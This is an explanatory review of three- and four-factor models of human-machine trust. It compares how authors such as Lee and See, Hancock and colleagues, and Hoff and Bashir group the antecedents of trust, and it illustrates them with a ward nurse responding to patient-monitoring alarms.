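# Three-factor and four-factor models of human-machine trust

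## What human-machine trust is and what its models call a factor

Human-machine trust is a person's attitude that a machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s, with machines ranging from factory controllers and autopilots to robots and AI systems that answer health questions. People sometimes trust machines too much and sometimes too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition of trust many later authors adopted, opens with examples of both. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

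Antecedents are the things that can raise or lower a person's trust in a machine, and models of human-machine trust sort them into a few groups. The common version has three groups: the person, the machine and the context. Other versions add a fourth, usually the task, the interaction between person and machine, or the organisation. Authors call these three-factor and four-factor models, but they use "factor" in three senses, and a fourth factor means something different in each.

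### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an individual's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine that acts on the individual's behalf. Because the definition refers to goals, it excludes cases where the individual does not depend on the agent for anything. Uncertainty and vulnerability must both be present. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) note in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that if either is missing, certainty and control take the place of trust. Someone who can easily check every output of a machine has little need to trust it.

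Lee and See settled a disagreement about the definition of trust by calling it an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 model of trust in organisations is a common starting point for work on machines, had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while others had defined it as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See borrowed a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain, and reliance is the behaviour, such as following the machine's advice or leaving it in control rather than switching it off.

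The distinction between trust, an attitude, and reliance, an act, matters because other things can affect whether people rely on a machine they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A researcher who treated reliance as trust would mistake a lack of time for low trust.

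Recent work supports the distinction between trust and reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI systems but not how much they trusted them. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts highly but relied on them little, because an AI system was easier to reach and let them ask anonymously. Interviews can show that such a gap exists, but not how common it is. Reliance is also hard to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that when studies count accepted advice, they may include people who had already reached the same answer alone.

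Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a machine that would justify trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Lee and See draw it as one axis of a graph, with trust as the other. Trust is well calibrated where the two match. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust when it falls short. The graph treats trustworthiness as capability, which one could in principle measure. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, points out that authors treat it this way only some of the time. Kohn and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived trustworthiness, which is the person's judgement of the machine's qualities. This judgement can be wrong, and it changes with experience even when the machine does not.

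### A nurse and an alarm

A nurse works on a hospital ward where patients wear sensors. When one patient's blood oxygen appears to drop below a set limit, the monitoring system sends an alarm to her phone. She is helping another patient out of bed and has to decide whether to leave him to check on the first.

The trustworthiness of a patient alarm system depends on how often its alarms mark a real deterioration and how often it misses one. A nurse's trust is her attitude that the alarms will help her keep patients safe when she cannot watch them all. Her reliance is her behavior, meaning whether she goes to a patient when an alarm rings her phone and whether she leaves a patient unobserved while the phone is silent. An antecedent is anything that changes her trust, such as last night's false alarms or a colleague's opinion of the system. Lee and See describe research in which false alarms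 slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was counteracted the effect.

According to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*, an intensive care nurse responds to between 150 and 400 alarms per patient in a shift, and only 5 to 13% of alarms lead to any clinical response. An alarm that leads to no response can still be correct, since a reading can cross its limit and recover without treatment. But many alarms are false, set off when a patient's movement disturbs a sensor or by the nurse's own handling. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a review of seven studies covering 389 nurses, reports that false alarms reduce trust in monitoring systems. In a Saudi study, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, nurses in units with frequent false alarms often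 disabled the alarms.

Too much trust is also a danger on the same wards. The nurses surveyed for *Impact of Hospital Nurses' Perception on Clinical Alarms and Patient Safety Culture* ranked overreliance on alarms to draw attention to patients as the second most important problem in managing alarms, after frequent false alarms.

People can also ignore an alarm for reasons other than distrust. A ward nurse interviewed for *Nurses' experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward* said she could not leave a patient she was helping to move, so an alarm at that moment did not help with care. A researcher who recorded only her response would see an ignored alarm and might attribute it to distrust.

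### Three things that authors call a factor

In this literature, "factor" most often means a group of antecedents, or possible causes of trust. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) use "factors" and "antecedents" as synonyms in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Before calculating anything, they drew up a list of possible causes by searching the literature on trust in robots and asking experts from the military, industry and academia what else might matter. They sorted the causes under robot, human and environment. In their longer report on the same work, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (2011), the list is headed "Three-Factor Classification Scheme for Antecedents of Trust".

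For the nurse, a three-factor model of this kind puts her experience with monitors under the person, the system's false-alarm rate under the machine, and the number of patients she has that night under the context. A fourth factor would add another heading, perhaps for the task of judging an oxygen reading. Items under the same heading need not be statistically related. Her experience and her general willingness to trust technology both belong under the person, even if neither predicts the other. The number of factors at this stage therefore depends on how researchers choose to divide the list, not on a statistical result.

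Statisticians use the word differently. Trust is a latent variable, something nobody can observe directly and researchers have to infer, often from answers to a questionnaire. Factor analysis is a method for such inference. It treats each answer as a weighted sum of a few unobserved variables plus a remainder peculiar to that question:

answer = (λ₁ × F₁) + (λ₂ × F₂) + (λ₃ × F₃) + remainder

The F terms are the latent factors, and the weights, written λ, are called loadings. Questions whose answers rise and fall together load on the same factor, and the analyst names the factor after what those questions seem to share.

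The latent factors need not match the headings under which the researchers wrote the questions. Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024), in *Robots for surgeons?*, started from an earlier list that divided the causes of trust into the system, the user and the environment. They wrote questions on all three and surveyed 197 people, some of whom worked or studied in health care. After they dropped two questions that overlapped too much with others, the remaining fourteen formed three factors that differed from the original divisions. One, which they named perceived risk, combined the robot's errors, the respondent's own stress and the riskiness of the surgery. Another combined the robot's predictability with the respondent's familiarity with it and understanding of how it works. The third contained the remaining questions, including those on the robot's reliability and appearance, the respondent's willingness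 to trust and the influence of culture. Szabó and colleagues acknowledged that this factor was hard to name.

If nurses answered in the same pattern, a question about the monitor's false alarms would cluster with a question about how stressful the nurse finds alarms, so a single factor would cover both the machine and the person. But the pattern comes from one modest online sample asked about surgical robots, and nurses may not answer the same way. Whatever the sample size, the method can only find factors that the questions touch on, so a questionnaire with nothing about the organisation will never produce an organisational factor.

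Finally, some authors use "factor" to mean a part of trust itself. The nurse may believe that the monitor catches real drops in oxygen, have little idea how it decides to sound an alarm, and feel sure that the hospital installed it for the patients' sake. These beliefs correspond to what Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Mayer and colleagues have a similar trio for trust between people (ability, integrity and benevolence), which Kohn and colleagues list as "Factors of Perceived Trustworthiness". A model of this kind describes what the nurse's trust consists of or rests on, and leaves out her patient load and the ward's staffing. One person or group can hold some of these beliefs more strongly than others. In a pilot study of an AI assessment platform, *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, respondents scored the system's performance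 at 3.62 out of 5 on average and its developers' intentions at 4.40.

Authors differ on whether belief in a machine's competence is part of trust or a cause of it. In the chain that Lee and See borrowed, beliefs come before the attitude of trust and contribute to it. Kohn and colleagues likewise place perceived ability, integrity and benevolence before trust, and observe that only one of the six components in Mayer's model is trust itself. The rest of this report counts such beliefs as dimensions of trust and uses "antecedent" only for causes outside the attitude.

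Papers can use "factor" for different things, so two papers can both report three factors and have none in common. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 2,187 people in China, uses "factors" for 19 antecedents. It uses "three dimensions of trust" for the trustor, the trustee and their context, which are the groups that Hancock and colleagues call factors. Hoff and Bashir's three, which *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* presents alongside Hancock's, are dispositional trust, which the nurse brings with her; situational trust, which varies with the circumstances; and learned trust, which comes from her knowledge of the system.

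### What a fourth factor would have to show

The number of groups matters for both design and research. Hancock and colleagues argue that designers can manipulate the robot's own characteristics directly, so it helps them to know how much of trust depends on those. Similarly, on the ward, the manufacturer can change the alarm's threshold, while the hospital decides on training and staffing. If the task belongs in its own group, a manufacturer that tests the alarm on one kind of task has learned less about nurses' trust than it may think. Researchers can use the headings as a checklist of what to measure, and an antecedent with no heading is easy to forget. Unclear concepts also cause problems. Kohn and colleagues warn that a researcher who measures a different facet of trust from the one intended may miss a real effect or get results that others cannot replicate.

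Three questions decide whether a grouping, with three headings or four, is a good one.

The classification is complete if every known antecedent of trust has a place in it, and clear if two people sorting the same list would put each item under the same heading. The nurse with too many patients is hard to classify because Hancock and colleagues list an operator's workload under the human and the demand to multitask under the environment, and her busy night is arguably both.

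Only data can show whether people's answers cluster under a classification's headings. The surgical-robot survey suggests that a tidy classification can fail this test. The headings could still serve as a checklist, but they would not describe how respondents organise their views, and the score for each heading would mix things that respondents keep apart.

Moving an antecedent of trust from one group to another does not change how well it predicts trust. The number of patients the nurse has tonight predicts her trust equally well whether a model files it under context or under a separate group for the task. A fourth group can improve prediction only if it adds something the three-group model did not measure, or if it separates antecedents that the three-group model had wrongly combined into a single score.

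## The three groups: person, machine and context

### From 22 factors to three headings

Researchers were sorting the factors that influence trust into person, machine and context before Hancock and colleagues published their meta-analysis in 2011. Adams and three co-authors used this grouping in *Trust in Automated Systems*, a 2003 literature review for Canada's defence research agency. Szabó and colleagues, who later based their surgical-robot survey on the review, report that Adams's team read about three hundred theoretical and research articles and found 22 factors that influence how trust in automation develops. Adams's team divided these factors into properties of the automated system, characteristics of the user, and the environment.

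Hancock and colleagues use the same headings. They cite the Canadian review on other points, such as the idea that some people are more inclined to trust than others, but they trace the headings to other research. Earlier work on teams of people and machines had recommended looking at the characteristics of both, and a study of operators' trust in rescue robots had added the surroundings.

Adams's team used the headings to organise a body of reading, whereas Hancock and colleagues wanted to calculate how strongly each group of antecedents is associated with trust. They assigned each study to a heading according to what its experimenters had varied. A short list of headings suited this purpose because only 19 of the 168 publications they collected were usable. Even with so few headings, they had enough studies to calculate separate results only for the subdivisions of the robot group. Their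 subdivisions of the person and the context are based only on reading and expert advice.

The 2011 scheme covered only robots. Hancock and colleagues left out studies of decision aids, which are programs that recommend a choice to a person, because robots can differ from them in mobility, sensors and the ability to act on the world. Whether people trust robots and other automation differently was an open question, and the researchers knew of few, if any, direct comparisons. Their rule would have excluded a study of the nurse's alarm. Kristin Schaefer, a co-author of Hancock and colleagues' journal article, led the work that removed this limit. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, by Schaefer, Billings and colleagues, compared the evidence on automation in general with the earlier results on robots. Their 2016 journal article with the same main title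 extended the meta-analysis to all kinds of automation.

Writers on AI have kept the three headings and borrowed new names for them from research on trust between people. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, call the person the trustor, the machine the trustee, and the rest the interactive context. They argue that trust between people, trust in automation and trust in AI share this structure, so findings about one can guide work on another. Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in machines*, also group the influences into human, technical and contextual factors. They take the grouping from an earlier source and present it in the literature review of a paper on their own experiment, so it is good evidence that the headings have become conventional but much weaker evidence that anyone has checked them again.

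### What each group contains

The factors listed under the three headings have changed a good deal since 2003, though the headings themselves have changed little. The table compares the 31 antecedents that Hancock and colleagues list for robots with those that Li and colleagues list for AI. Li and colleagues do not subdivide their groups, so the rows match their items only approximately.

| Group | Subdivision | Hancock and colleagues, for robots | Li and colleagues, for AI |
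|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Ability | Demographics, prior experience, engagement, expertise, competency, compliance with the robot, workload, situation awareness | Demographics, familiarity, self-efficacy |
| Person | Traits | Self-confidence, propensity to trust, comfort with robots, attitudes towards robots, personality | Propensity to trust, enjoyment, emotional experience, sense of control |
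| Machine | Performance | Behaviour, dependability, reliability, predictability, level of automation, failure rate, false alarms | Competence, robustness |
| Machine | Attributes | Human-like features, robot personality, robot type, adaptability, proximity | Human-like features, warmth, transparency and explainability, fairness, privacy protection, accountability |
| Context | Team | In-group membership, culture, shared mental models | Culture, social influence, support for using AI |
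| Context | Task | Task type, complexity, multitasking | None |
| Context | Neither team nor task | None | Perceived uncertainties, perceived benefits, safeguards |

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Teammates have shared mental models when they understand the task and the equipment in the same way. Self-efficacy, as Li and colleagues use it, is someone's confidence that they can use AI effectively.

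A typical factor in the person group is the propensity to trust, a stable tendency to trust other people or technology in general. Li and colleagues explain that someone with a high propensity will rely on a system without much evidence that it is reliable. The trait should therefore matter most early on, when a nurse new to the ward has not yet seen how reliable the alarm is.

Knowledge may either raise or lower trust. In the research that Hancock and colleagues review, experts are less likely to trust a system blindly, while people with little expertise are more willing to trust it. Yet Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that people more familiar with AI trust it more. These results are compatible if knowledge brings trust closer to how trustworthy the machine is, raising it for a good machine and lowering it for a poor one. Li and colleagues similarly write that familiarity helps people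 trust AI appropriately. A study that measures only the average change in trust could miss this effect.

Reliability is the plainest example of a machine factor. Trust falls when a system makes more errors or when people cannot predict what it will do. A machine's attributes can also change trust when its performance stays the same. Hancock and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a robot more when it is physically close to them, that they tend to trust a polite robot, and that politeness can make up for low reliability. A manufacturer that reduces an alarm's false alerts earns more trust by making the alarm more trustworthy. Giving the alarm a pleasanter manner may also increase trust, but a nurse would have no better reason to rely on it, and the result could be overtrust.

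The effect of transparency, meaning how far people can see how an AI system reaches a decision, varies between studies. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which graphics and text about an AI program's decision process increased trust, a simulated military target-detection task in which the degree of transparency made no significant difference, and a film-rating task in which more transparency reduced trust. They suspect that too much information confuses people.

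Culture is the typical context factor, and the only one on both lists. Hancock and colleagues report that people from some collectivist cultures gave robots higher trust ratings than people from individualistic ones. Culture can also change the effects of other antecedents. In a survey of 17 countries that Li and colleagues cite, younger people generally trusted AI more than older people did, but in China and South Korea older people trusted it more. A model that treats age as a person factor with one fixed effect would mispredict the age difference in those two countries.

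The rest of the context group differs from paper to paper. Hancock and colleagues include team and task factors, most of which came from the experts they consulted. Li and colleagues leave out the task and include factors from society at large, such as safeguards, meaning institutional protections like data protection law. They cite a study in which only 19 to 21% of Australians thought the existing safeguards adequate for AI, and in which people's view of the safeguards strongly predicted their trust. Zhu and colleagues include the task, along with education systems, regional values, and whether someone works at an ordinary computer or in virtual reality.

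Two papers could both report an effect of context when one had varied how many tasks a soldier had to do at once and the other had asked about privacy law. The person and machine groups at least each have a consistent subject across papers. Context seems to include whatever fits neither group, and most proposals for a fourth group begin by splitting context.

In the person group, Hancock and colleagues list compliance with the robot as one of a person's abilities. Compliance is a form of reliance, and people rely on a robot partly because they trust it, so the list of causes of trust includes one of its likely effects.

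### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, offer a different set of three. They reviewed 101 papers, containing 127 studies, from January 2002 to June 2013. Each study had to be an experiment in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and had to measure how trust related to another variable. They also accepted studies that measured a trust-related behaviour, so some of their evidence is about reliance.

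Hancock and colleagues sort the causes of trust by whether they lie in the person, the machine or the surroundings. Hoff and Bashir sort the variation in trust itself into parts they call layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation regardless of the system. It varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as the kind of system, the difficulty of the task, the workload and the risks, and on the person's temporary states, such as mood, attention, or confidence about the task. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust forms before the person uses the system, and draws on its reputation and on experience with similar systems. Dynamic learned trust changes during use, as the person sees how the system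 performs.

Suppose two nurses start work in the same week on a ward with an alarm system. One is wary of all gadgets, so the two differ in dispositional trust. Both trust the alarm less on a night when a patient is very ill, which is a change in situational trust. Colleagues have told both nurses that the system is decent, which sets their initial learned trust. After a week in which most of its alerts are false, their dynamic learned trust has fallen.

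Experiments that follow trust over time support the distinction between initial and dynamic trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes a memory test in which 75 people each made 40 attempts to pick out an image they had seen before. Each time, they answered alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and answered again. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. If the same holds for a nurse responding to alarms, a false alert would lower the nurse's trust more than a correct alert would raise it, and trust would steadily fall in a system that is right half the time.

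People's beliefs about a machine before they use it still affect their trust during use. In a simulated drone surveillance mission, Zhu and colleagues separated static trust, formed before the interaction, from dynamic trust, formed during it. Static trust strongly predicted dynamic trust when people worked at an ordinary computer, and it also shaped dynamic trust in virtual reality. Designers therefore have reason to consider what information people receive before use. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) discuss tutorials and user guides for automated cars as sources of this information.

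The two models can seem to match, with dispositional trust corresponding to the person, situational trust to the context and learned trust to the machine. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) comes close to this match in its summary of Hoff and Bashir, in which internal factors such as age and culture affect dispositional trust, while external factors such as the type of task affect situational trust.

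Situational trust does not match any one group because it draws on all three. Self-confidence and mood belong to the person, and the kind of system belongs to the machine. Pak et al. themselves count the automated system among the external factors.

Learned trust also doesn't fit within any one of the three groups. Hancock and colleagues list prior experience under the person and false alarms under the machine, but learning depends on both. A monitor's excellent record doesn't affect the dynamic learned trust of a nurse who has never used it. Hancock and colleagues place culture under context, while Hoff and Bashir place it under dispositional trust, since people carry their culture from one machine to the next.

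The three-group model has no heading for time. The 2011 list has one entry for false alarms, whether the nurse heard about them from a colleague or answered three last night. Hancock and colleagues say that trust is dynamic, but the studies available to them could hardly have shown it, because nearly all had measured trust with a single self-report after the interaction.

The two models are useful for different questions. A hospital that finds its nurses distrust a new alarm can use the three groups to work out whether the manufacturer, the ward manager or a trainer could fix the problem. Hoff and Bashir's layers can help it judge whether the distrust will fade. Low initial trust may recover if the alarm performs well, but a nurse's general wariness of gadgets probably will not change much in a month. Because the models divide trust in different ways, finding three parts in one is no evidence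 that the other should have three.

### Items that are hard to place

Five antecedents move from heading to heading, or drop out of the lists altogether, depending on the author.

| Antecedent | Hancock and colleagues | Hoff and Bashir | Li and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Person (ability) | Situational, external | Not listed | Context |
| Perceived risk | Not listed, but discussed | Situational, external | Context | In no group; part of how static trust forms |
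| Self-confidence | Person (traits) | Situational, internal | Person, as self-efficacy with AI | Not listed |
| Maker's reputation | Not listed, but discussed | Initial learned | Not listed for AI; context for trust between people | Not listed |
| Culture | Context (team) | Dispositional | Context | Context and person |

**Workload.** The disagreement here is partly about words, because workload can mean the demands of a job or the strain those demands put on someone. Two nurses who each have six patients face the same demands, but the more experienced one may feel less strain. If workload means strain, it is reasonable to group it with the person and multitasking with the context, as Hancock and colleagues do. Researchers who set the workload by assigning more tasks are changing the demands, so Pearson et al. (2016) treat workload as a situational factor in their study of trust in human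 and automated sources of information.

A clear definition would settle which group workload belongs to, but not whether workload raises or lowers trust. Zhu and colleagues report that errors become more likely as demands rise, and that trust often falls because people decide to do the work themselves. They also cite research in which people trusted a system more when a visual search came close to the limit of what they could manage. A moderately busy nurse might therefore check patients herself, while an overwhelmed one might rely on the alarm. The overwhelmed nurse may have no alternative, in which case she relies on the alarm more without trusting it more.

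**Perceived risk.** Hancock and colleagues leave perceived risk off their list, but they say in their discussion that operators almost always avoid a robot when its perceived risk exceeds its perceived benefit. Their introduction describes SWORD, a military robot that the United States sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work properly in dangerous conditions. Pearson and colleagues count perceived risk as situational, and Li and colleagues put the closely related perceived uncertainties under context.

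A judgement of risk draws on all three groups at once. A nurse's sense of the risk in trusting an alarm depends on how often it misses a real problem, how ill the patient is and how anxious she tends to be. Li and colleagues describe several antecedents of trust that work by changing perceived risk. Familiarity with AI, which they list under the person, reduces it, and so does a system's ability to explain itself, which they list under the machine. Perceived risk therefore seems to mediate between other causes and trust. Classifying it as a context factor means attributing to the context effects that began in the person or the machine.

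Perceived benefits are similarly hard to classify. Li and colleagues acknowledge that benefits could also count as characteristics of the AI system, but they place them under context because the same system may make one worker more efficient and put another out of a job. Risk influences trust, but some risk is also a condition for it, because by Lee and See's definition someone with nothing to lose is not trusting at all.

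**Self-confidence.** Most authors agree that self-confidence belongs to the person, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. Hancock and colleagues report that highly self-confident people are less likely to develop trust in a robot, and that people with low self-confidence may trust it more than they should. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that people with high self-efficacy, who are sure they can use automation well, trust it more. These results need not conflict. A nurse who is confident that she can spot a deteriorating patient unaided has less need of the alarm, but if she is also confident that she can set it up and read it correctly, she has more reason to use it. A questionnaire that adds the two kinds of confidence together would let their effects cancel out.

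Szabó and colleagues measured competence by asking about the surgeon's skill in operating the robot, not the respondent's. People who rated that skill higher were more willing to have robotic surgery (r = 0.53). For a patient, the operator's competence is arguably part of the context.

Hoff and Bashir have good reason to treat self-confidence as situational, because it depends on the task. An experienced ward nurse may be sure of her judgement about breathing but much less sure about heart rhythms. If so, a single self-confidence score, treated as a stable trait, would poorly predict her trust in different kinds of alarm.

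The maker's reputation does not appear on the 2011 list either, though Hancock and colleagues mention robots that military units never took "out of the box", often because the robots already had a bad reputation. The omission could matter, because the designer's reputation had one of the stronger correlations with willingness to have robotic surgery among the items in the surgical-robot survey (r = 0.60). Only the robot's reliability (0.78) and a general willingness to trust technology (0.67) had higher positive correlations. Willingness is an intention and not trust itself, but the correlation is strong enough to justify giving reputation a heading.

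A manufacturer's reputation is hard to place in the three groups because the manufacturer is not the machine, the nurse or the ward. A manufacturer can adjust an alarm's threshold in an afternoon, but its reputation depends on its past products and what other people say about them. Reputation affects the nurse only through what she has heard, which is a reason to group it with her knowledge, as Hoff and Bashir in effect do by placing it under initial learned trust. But what she has heard may be wrong, like the gossip about false-alarm rates that Lee and See describe, and it can spread through a whole hospital without any change in the alarm or in individual nurses' experience of it. For trust between people, Li and colleagues treat a stranger's reputation as an institutional cue, along with the person's profession, and place it under context. An author could also reasonably put reputation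 in a separate group for the organisation.

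## What a fourth group contains

No four-factor model of human-machine trust is as widely accepted as the person, machine and context scheme. Authors who add a fourth group choose the task, the organisation, other people, or the interaction between person and machine, and some name a fourth group in one sentence and then use another scheme. The three-group model mostly places the task, the organisation and other people under context. An interaction group also takes items from the person and machine groups.

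### The task

Rahman (2025) gives the plainest list of four in *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover*. Rahman writes that a worker's trust in a robot can depend on the robot, the task, the task environment and the other people involved. The list has no group for the worker, so it consists of one group for the machine and three for context.

Rahman doesn't use the four headings to calculate trust. Participants assembled a car's centre console with a robot arm, and Rahman estimated their trust from the robot's performance and its faults:

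trust now = (b₁ × performance now) + (b₂ × performance one step earlier) + (c₁ × faults now) + (c₂ × faults one step earlier) + noise

Rahman leaves other variables out because earlier work found that these two influence trust most, and because a longer model would be harder to use. The task can still affect trust through the coefficients b and c, which Rahman says can depend on the task, the person and the robot. The same fault could therefore reduce trust more in one task than in another. A nurse might lose more trust in an alarm that missed a drop in oxygen if the patient had just come out of surgery than if he were about to go home. All 32 participants did the same assembly job, so the experiment could not show whether the coefficients change with the task.

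Other papers include the task in a heading but do not have four groups. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) sorts the influences on trust into task, human and robot, and puts safety, task site, task duration and cognitive load under the task. *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) and *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) each have a single group for "task and environment". A three-factor model can therefore differ from a four-factor model only in putting task and environment in the same group.

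Giving the task its own group would also leave only team items, such as culture, communication and shared mental models, in the context group of Hancock and colleagues, because they divide context into team and task. None of those items describes a person's physical surroundings. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust and the brain, suggests some items that would fit better, such as physical layout, weather and other systems nearby. It also warns that what counts as environment depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the system. For example, the hospital's wireless network belongs to the environment if the nurse's alarm system is defined as the sensor and the phone, but it is part of the machine if the system is defined as the whole monitoring service.

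### The organisation

Hosawi and Stone (2025) come close to a four-group model in the introduction to *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Collaboration*, their review of trust between operators and AI systems. They list the AI system, the operator, a joint set of interaction and contextual factors, and the organisation's support for people who work with AI. The joint set includes the nature of the task, shared mental models and the make-up of the team.

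When they discuss the factors one by one, however, they use three groups: the AI system, the operator, and context and task. Organisational culture, which covers policies on AI use, norms of transparency and support for staff, now falls under context, and interaction design falls under the AI system. Their introduction is better read as a list of topics than as a four-part model.

Lee and See's 2004 review is a better-established source for an organisational heading. Hosawi and Stone reproduce Sheridan's modified version of its diagram of trust and reliance. A large box at the top shows the context in which trust forms, which has four parts: the individual's experience and personality, the organisation's policies and procedures, the culture's shared norms about technology, and the work environment. The automation appears elsewhere in the diagram, making five headings in all. Deriving a four-factor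 model from it would mean merging two of these headings and treating the person as part of the context.

The organisation is worth treating separately because it can change how much trust a job requires. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) cites Lee and See's point that trust matters less in a hierarchical organisation run by fixed procedures, because order and stability reduce uncertainty. Suppose the hospital requires nurses to answer every oxygen alarm within two minutes. The nurse then goes to the patient whether or not she trusts the alarm, so the rule changes her reliance on it without changing how much she trusts it.

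Governance, meaning the controls on how an organisation develops and deploys a machine, may affect trust in yet another way. In *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found conceptual papers arguing that governance is a necessary condition for trust in AI. If so, a reliable machine can't make up for missing controls. Lockey and colleagues also point out that the people who read an AI system's explanations are not always the ones who benefit from them. A hospital might gain from an explanation that persuades nurses to follow an alarm, even if it doesn't help them judge the alarm.

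A group for the organisation would still have to cover two organisations: the hospital, which writes the rules for answering alarms, and the manufacturer, which has a reputation. The nurse's manager can change the rules but not the manufacturer's reputation.

### Other people

Yagoda (2011) gives the most attention to other people in *What! You Want Me to Trust a Robot?*, a master's thesis that developed a questionnaire on trust in robots. Two of her five headings are about the team. Team configuration covers the operator, teammates, supervisors and subject experts. Team process covers matters such as communication, coordination and planning. The other three headings are context, task and system.

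Yagoda's example is a search-and-rescue team that flies a drone. The operator has to keep checking with a mission specialist and a flight director that the drone has collected the right data. Yagoda points out that an operator may doubt whether a teammate can work with the robot effectively. On the ward, the nurse may trust the monitor but not the colleague who attached the sensor. Her doubt is about a person, but it still gives her a reason to discount the alarm.

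Yagoda asked 20 specialists in human-robot interaction to assess her items, and 11 did. Two of them suggested dividing an item called "previous knowledge" into knowledge of the task, the human team members, the physical environment and the overall system. Two also suggested the same division for "feedback". Rahman listed almost exactly the same headings 14 years later. His list may have no place for the worker because its headings are things the worker can know about.

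The specialists' answers are weak evidence for the five headings, because Yagoda asked them to rate items that she had already sorted. She did not ask them to sort the items themselves, which would have shown whether other people draw the lines in the same places. Her standard for keeping an item was also lenient. She adapted a formula by Lawshe, in which n is the number of experts who call an item essential and N is the size of the panel:

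content validity ratio = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

With 11 experts, an item needs a ratio of at least 0.59, which means nine of them must support it. Yagoda kept the 0.59 minimum but replaced N/2 with N/4 to suit a rating scale with five points instead of three. Support from five of the 11 experts was then enough.

### Interaction as a group or a relation

*An empirical investigation of trust in AI in a Chinese petrochemical enterprise* gives interaction its own category in a table of earlier studies. This category contains the quality of the interaction, the type of relationship between a customer and a chatbot, reciprocal self-disclosure (each side revealing things about itself), and keeping a human in the loop. Of the table's six other categories, performance, transparency, representation and voice describe the machine, and emotion and personal traits describe the user. Context has no category,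 so merging the seven would give another three-group model, made up of person, machine and interaction.

An obvious objection to an interaction group is that interaction is a relation between the person and the machine, and so can't be a third thing alongside them. In a statistical model, a relation of this kind is a product of two variables:

trust = a + (b × person) + (c × machine) + (d × person × machine)

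The coefficient d measures how much the machine's effect depends on the person. A separate interaction group would need its own variable that could change while everything about the nurse, the alarm and the ward stayed the same. Readers can check whether the items that authors list under interaction meet this requirement.

*Framing Factors* (Cameron, Aitken and colleagues, 2015), a critique of Hancock and colleagues' model, describes an experiment with a robot that adapted its speech to experts by naming tools without explaining them. Experts found the adapted robot more effective and less patronising. The fit between the robot's speech and the listener's knowledge mattered, but it can't change unless the speech or the listener does. Fit is a relation between the two, so the product term covers it.

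**Interdependence.** Hosawi and Stone draw on interdependence theory, which concerns partners who need each other to reach a shared goal. In a team of people and AI, they argue, the operator has to trust the AI in its role, and the AI has to fill that role reliably. How much two partners depend on each other can change while the partners stay the same. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* contrasts work in which the robot leads and the human supervises with work in which they are equals and each one's steps depend on the other's. An experimenter could put the same person and robot in both arrangements. Interdependence therefore meets the requirement, but the change is in the division of work, which Yagoda already lists under the task as "task allocation". On the ward, the hospital might tell the nurse to check only the patients the alarm picks out,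 or to keep up her usual rounds as well.

**History.** Suppose two nurses with the same background use the same model of alarm, and by chance one has a week full of false alerts. By the end of the week, the nurses differ in what they have learned, which Hancock and colleagues already list under the person as prior experience. Hoff and Bashir handle it through learned trust. In Rahman's equation, history enters as the robot's performance and faults one step earlier.

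*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, includes a diagram in which the machine gives off cues about its trustworthiness and the user interprets them on the line between the two. The paper proposes that the influence of general beliefs, such as a propensity to trust machines, fades as the user learns more about a system. It bases this partly on research into trust between people and offers it as a proposition to test. If it is right, interaction, unlike a group of factors, would change how much the person group counts.

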